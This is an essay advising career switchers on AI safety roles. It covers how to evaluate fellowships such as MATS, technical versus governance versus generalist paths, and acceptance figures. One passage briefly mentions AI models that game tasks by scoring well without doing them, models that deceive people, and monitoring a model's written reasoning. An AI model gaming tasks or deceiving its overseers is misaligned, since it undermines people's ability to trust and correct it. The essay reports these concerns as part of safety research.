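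Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed out. Most programs score their applicants, and those just above and just below the cutoff are probably about equally able. If the ones who got in are much more likely to be working full-time in AI safety eighteen months later, the program probably helped. Economists have used this method, called regression discontinuity design, to study research grants and start-up accelerators. Researchers could find most outcomes on LinkedIn, though programs would need a legal basis for using old applications this way.

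MATS has no single cutoff because each stream ranks its own applicants. It could instead compare the 126 people who got offers for summer 2026 with the 63 on the waitlist, leaving out anyone on the waitlist who later got an offer. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second ended up in the field, the gap would be nearly three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. A ten-point gap would be only about one and a half times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Smaller programs would have to pool their data.

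Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety faster, whether or not they would have got there eventually. In an earlier survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. Kidd also said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had not published the results.

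Kidd objected to a commenter's suggestion that MATS choose by lottery among its best applicants. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and Kidd thinks wasting the best mentors' time could do real harm if advanced AI is only a few years away. These objections are reasonable, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't change how fellows are chosen. Such a study could also test whether MATS helps people find their first job sooner.

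A commenter who works with the bootcamp ML4Good argued that in a cohort of 15, the best three participants may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that comparing applicants near the cutoff would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make more difference to those near the cutoff. Nobody has the data to settle this. The audit prompted ML4Good to publish its own impact assessment, including a response rate and the full cost per outcome. The assessment has no comparison group yet, but ML4Good aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

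## How should a switcher choose between technical research, governance and other roles?

Personal fit should probably matter more than the type of job. Richard Ngo (2023) wrote in *AGI safety career advice* that the difference between being great and being mediocre at a job outweighs most other differences in impact between AI safety jobs. Ngo uses "fit" to mean a combination of what someone is really good at and what they really enjoy. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* gives similar advice. But many switchers could do more than one of these jobs well, and the paths differ in their openings, barriers and potential for harm.

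### The case for technical research

Experienced software engineers may have the shortest route. 80,000 Hours thinks strong engineers can apply right away for jobs running experiments, even without a background in machine learning. People who are very strong at maths may suit theoretical research, but it has fewer openings. Becoming a research lead usually takes longer, and the vast majority of research leads have a PhD.

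The guide gives two rough tests from employers. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview engineers who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to talk to anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Both tests are several years old. Coding agents can now do much of this work, so passing with an agent's help is weaker evidence of skill than passing was when the tests were written.

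Engineers can also contribute without becoming researchers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that DeepMind's AGI safety team had recently set up a small engineering group to speed up everyone else's experiments. He said engineers who work quickly in complex systems could have a big impact there even if they knew nothing about research or machine learning.

Technical newcomers also have more training places to apply for. In April 2026, a field-builder reviewing the published evidence on hiring counted roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships and guessed that they produce a few hundred graduates a year. Research fellowships produce several times as many. The extra places give technical newcomers more chances to find a mentor, though they don't necessarily make entry easier.

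Technical skills also keep other options open. 80,000 Hours notes that governance work often benefits from technical training and industry experience, which most people lack. Moving from non-technical to technical work looks harder. A mathematician and former civil servant wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that organisations can teach technical people to lead, but that all the non-technical staff the writer had tried to teach maths dropped out. That is one teacher's experience, and many governance jobs need no maths.

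### Could safety research make things worse?

Some critics think safety researchers at AI companies help speed up the technology they are worried about. 80,000 Hours itself lists "a real risk of doing harm" among the drawbacks of technical research. Someone who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the forum LessWrong, argued in a public exchange with Ryan Kidd of MATS that well-paid machine learning jobs in industry attract the most applicants and are also a central cause of the risk from AI. If so, a fellowship that fills such jobs could do harm even if its fellows mean well.

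Nanda thinks useful safety work will usually also improve a model's capabilities, because safety research aims to get models to do what people want, and companies can sell that. For example, a model that finds ways to score well on a task without really doing it is both a safety problem and a worse product. Nanda is more suspicious of safety work that could never make a system better, though he makes an exception for evaluations, which measure what a model can or would do. He would ask whether a project advances safety more than general capabilities.

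Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, objected that if a piece of safety work makes the product better, the company might do it anyway, and the safety researcher would add little. Nanda answered that companies tend to fix problems in a hurry once they appear. They usually train the model on more examples of good behaviour, which often works, but he expects it to fail against a model that deceives people. A safety team can prepare better methods in advance, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

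Nanda's test can be hard to apply, but Ngo shows how it might work for scalable oversight, the use of AI models to help people supervise more powerful ones. A model may recognise a good answer but be unable to produce one. Closing that gap makes the model more capable, which Ngo thinks could be good or bad. A model may also detect a wrong answer but be unable to explain the error in terms a person can follow. Ngo considers closing this second gap a clear gain for safety because it helps people check the model's work.

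These answers work better for individual projects than for the choice of employer. A researcher could pass Nanda's test every day and still help a company attract staff and customers. Nanda also worked for one of these companies, so he had a stake in the answer. Switchers who find the objection convincing can still do technical research at a non-profit, a university or a government institute, although companies can also use the research these places publish.

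Researchers may also struggle to influence a company from the inside. Beth Barnes, who leads the evaluation non-profit METR, thinks many technical people join AI companies hoping to steer big decisions, then spend most of their time on research and lack the skills for internal politics. Nanda partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that joining a company simply because one cares about safety is probably better than nothing, but that people do much better with a plan. At DeepMind, a few senior people dealt with the rest of the organisation, and most of the safety staff supported them with evidence and working code. He would send only certain people to companies that care less about safety, mainly those who can work happily with colleagues they disagree with and still think for themselves.

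### The case for governance

Governance organisations seem to lack people who know how government works from the inside. The employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 named this as the main skills gap for governance roles. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, what regulators can do, or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Employers also wanted people who can explain technical issues to non-experts, work with opponents, and accept partial wins. Few of the interviews covered governance, so these findings are suggestive at best.

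The April 2026 review reached a similar conclusion from newer, unpublished data, which suggested a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. It found almost no recent public information on what governance organisations want, and the most thorough public post on the subject dated from 2023. At least a few governance fellowships left places unfilled despite having plenty of applicants. They may have struggled to find people who met their requirements, though a cautious selection process could also explain the unfilled places.

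New laws could create more jobs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress, each of which would set up an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the government would need people who can test models. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to independent organisations, so those organisations would need to hire testers. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. Auditing jobs may come sooner, because the White House's SI Force has told the leading developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Moving to Washington for a job that depends on one of these bills would be risky, but people who already work in US policy have a good reason to learn about AI now.

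Governance also has barriers that effort can't always remove. Most US policy jobs require living in Washington or spending a lot of time there, and EU policy jobs tend to be in Brussels. Some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance, or a law or policy degree. Much of the knowledge employers want is hard to learn from reading, because it concerns political timing, personal relationships and how a bureaucracy behaves. The employers that MATS Research interviewed therefore preferred placements in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks to policy projects done in isolation.

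Ngo suggests short master's degrees and policy fellowships as faster routes into mid-career policy roles, and says even a small amount of visible AI expertise helps. He advises people who want to do governance research to choose one narrow topic and write about it. In 2023 he thought a beginner could produce something new within six months, though this may now take longer because the field has grown. He also saw a need for people who can get things done inside large organisations, which many career switchers have experience doing. In his view, AI companies respond better to a specific proposal with someone ready to lead it than to a general request to care more about safety.

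### Is one path easier to enter?

In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 107 of the 1,683 applicants who selected its Empirical track (6.4%), 20 of the 373 who selected Technical Governance (5.4%), and 17 of the 445 who selected Policy & Strategy (3.8%). These figures aren't enough to decide which type of role a switcher should choose.

Applicants could tick several tracks, and the figures include each offer under every track the applicant ticked. The five tracks add up to 186 offers, although MATS made only 126. So some of the 17 people listed under Policy & Strategy may have received offers to do technical research.

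Looking only at applicants who didn't tick Empirical partly removes the overlap. Assuming everyone ticked at least one track, there were 520 of these applicants, and they received 19 offers (3.7%). This still doesn't show that a given person would do better by choosing technical work. The groups had different backgrounds, and a lawyer who can't code wouldn't have a 6.4% chance just by ticking Empirical. The number of offers also depends on how many mentors each area has.

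### Are generalists harder to find than researchers?

Some people in the field think newcomers focus too much on research and policy. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a 2026 panel announcement, calls generalists the field's biggest talent bottleneck. Two organisations that run a residency for generalists counted about seven fellowships for non-research jobs, with around 300 fellows expected in 2026.

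Research managers also seem to be scarce. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which draws on a conversation with Kidd, explains that the job requires both management experience and some familiarity with the research, and that most people interested in AI safety would rather do research themselves. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and former project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do well. Kidd also saw a need for executives, and 80,000 Hours thinks that someone who has managed and grown a team of 30 or more could make a big difference even with little AI experience.

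The evidence that the field needs more founders is weaker. 80,000 Hours says the field lacks them and that plenty of funding is available, especially for companies working on interpretability and security. But the April 2026 review found no solid data showing a shortage, and its author knew of no incubator that had reported one. There may be enough potential founders, but too little support for them.

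Openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, but the organisations behind the residency say that often no more than five have the basic combination of commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety and general competence. They say research openings attract dozens of qualified people. They base this on their own experience and on anecdotes, and they were advertising their program at the time.

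This is partly because "operations" covers different jobs. Employers can often hire finance and legal specialists from outside the field. A program manager has to judge which projects matter, so employers want someone who already knows the field.

Employers may also reject people who could have learned quickly. In a small set of interviews with AI safety organisations, mostly in governance and field-building, one employer thought a research manager without a research-related background would struggle, while another thought a senior professional could pick up the context in weeks. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions, and that person learned the context in weeks and did very well. The interviewers also suspected that some hiring managers mistake a lack of context for a lack of commitment. But a manager who has hired many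 people into technical teams said they would choose a former MATS fellow over an experienced manager with an MBA, because they could teach the fellow to manage but couldn't teach the other candidate enough technical judgement to set priorities.

The shortage is therefore real for many employers, but generalist jobs aren't an easy way into the field. An experienced manager who learns the field has a good chance of standing out among several hundred applications. A recent graduate who chooses operations because research looks too competitive will probably struggle, since the shortage is mostly of senior people.

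### Two examples

For a software engineer in London who has spent eight years on large systems but has never trained a model, 80,000 Hours' reasoning implies applying now for engineering jobs on safety teams. Nanda's implies spending at most a month on the basics, then doing small projects while looking for teams that need someone to build research tools. An engineer who accepts the objection to AI companies can limit the search to non-profits and the British government's AI Security Institute. One who has managed people and liked it should also apply for research management jobs, where Kidd sees a shortage. The engineer can leave governance for later, because a few years of technical work would be useful there.

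A British civil servant who has spent ten years regulating energy companies and can't code, for example, would gain little by starting with Nanda's technical plan, and Nanda says that AI safety needs good civil servants. They already have the government experience that MATS's interviewees found so hard to get, but they lack knowledge of AI. A part-time course could teach them the basics. Ngo would then advise them to write about one narrow question. His list of neglected topics includes how a government can audit technology companies, which is close to their current work.

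The civil servant's citizenship and contacts are most useful in Britain, so the American bills should matter little to them. The safest first move is probably a transfer to AI work within the British government, which would let them build a track record without giving up their salary. If they prefer running organisations to making policy, they could apply for operations jobs instead. Joping Chai, who spoke on BlueDot Impact's panel, worked for Singapore's Public Service Division and in business before becoming people and operations manager at Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deception by AI models.
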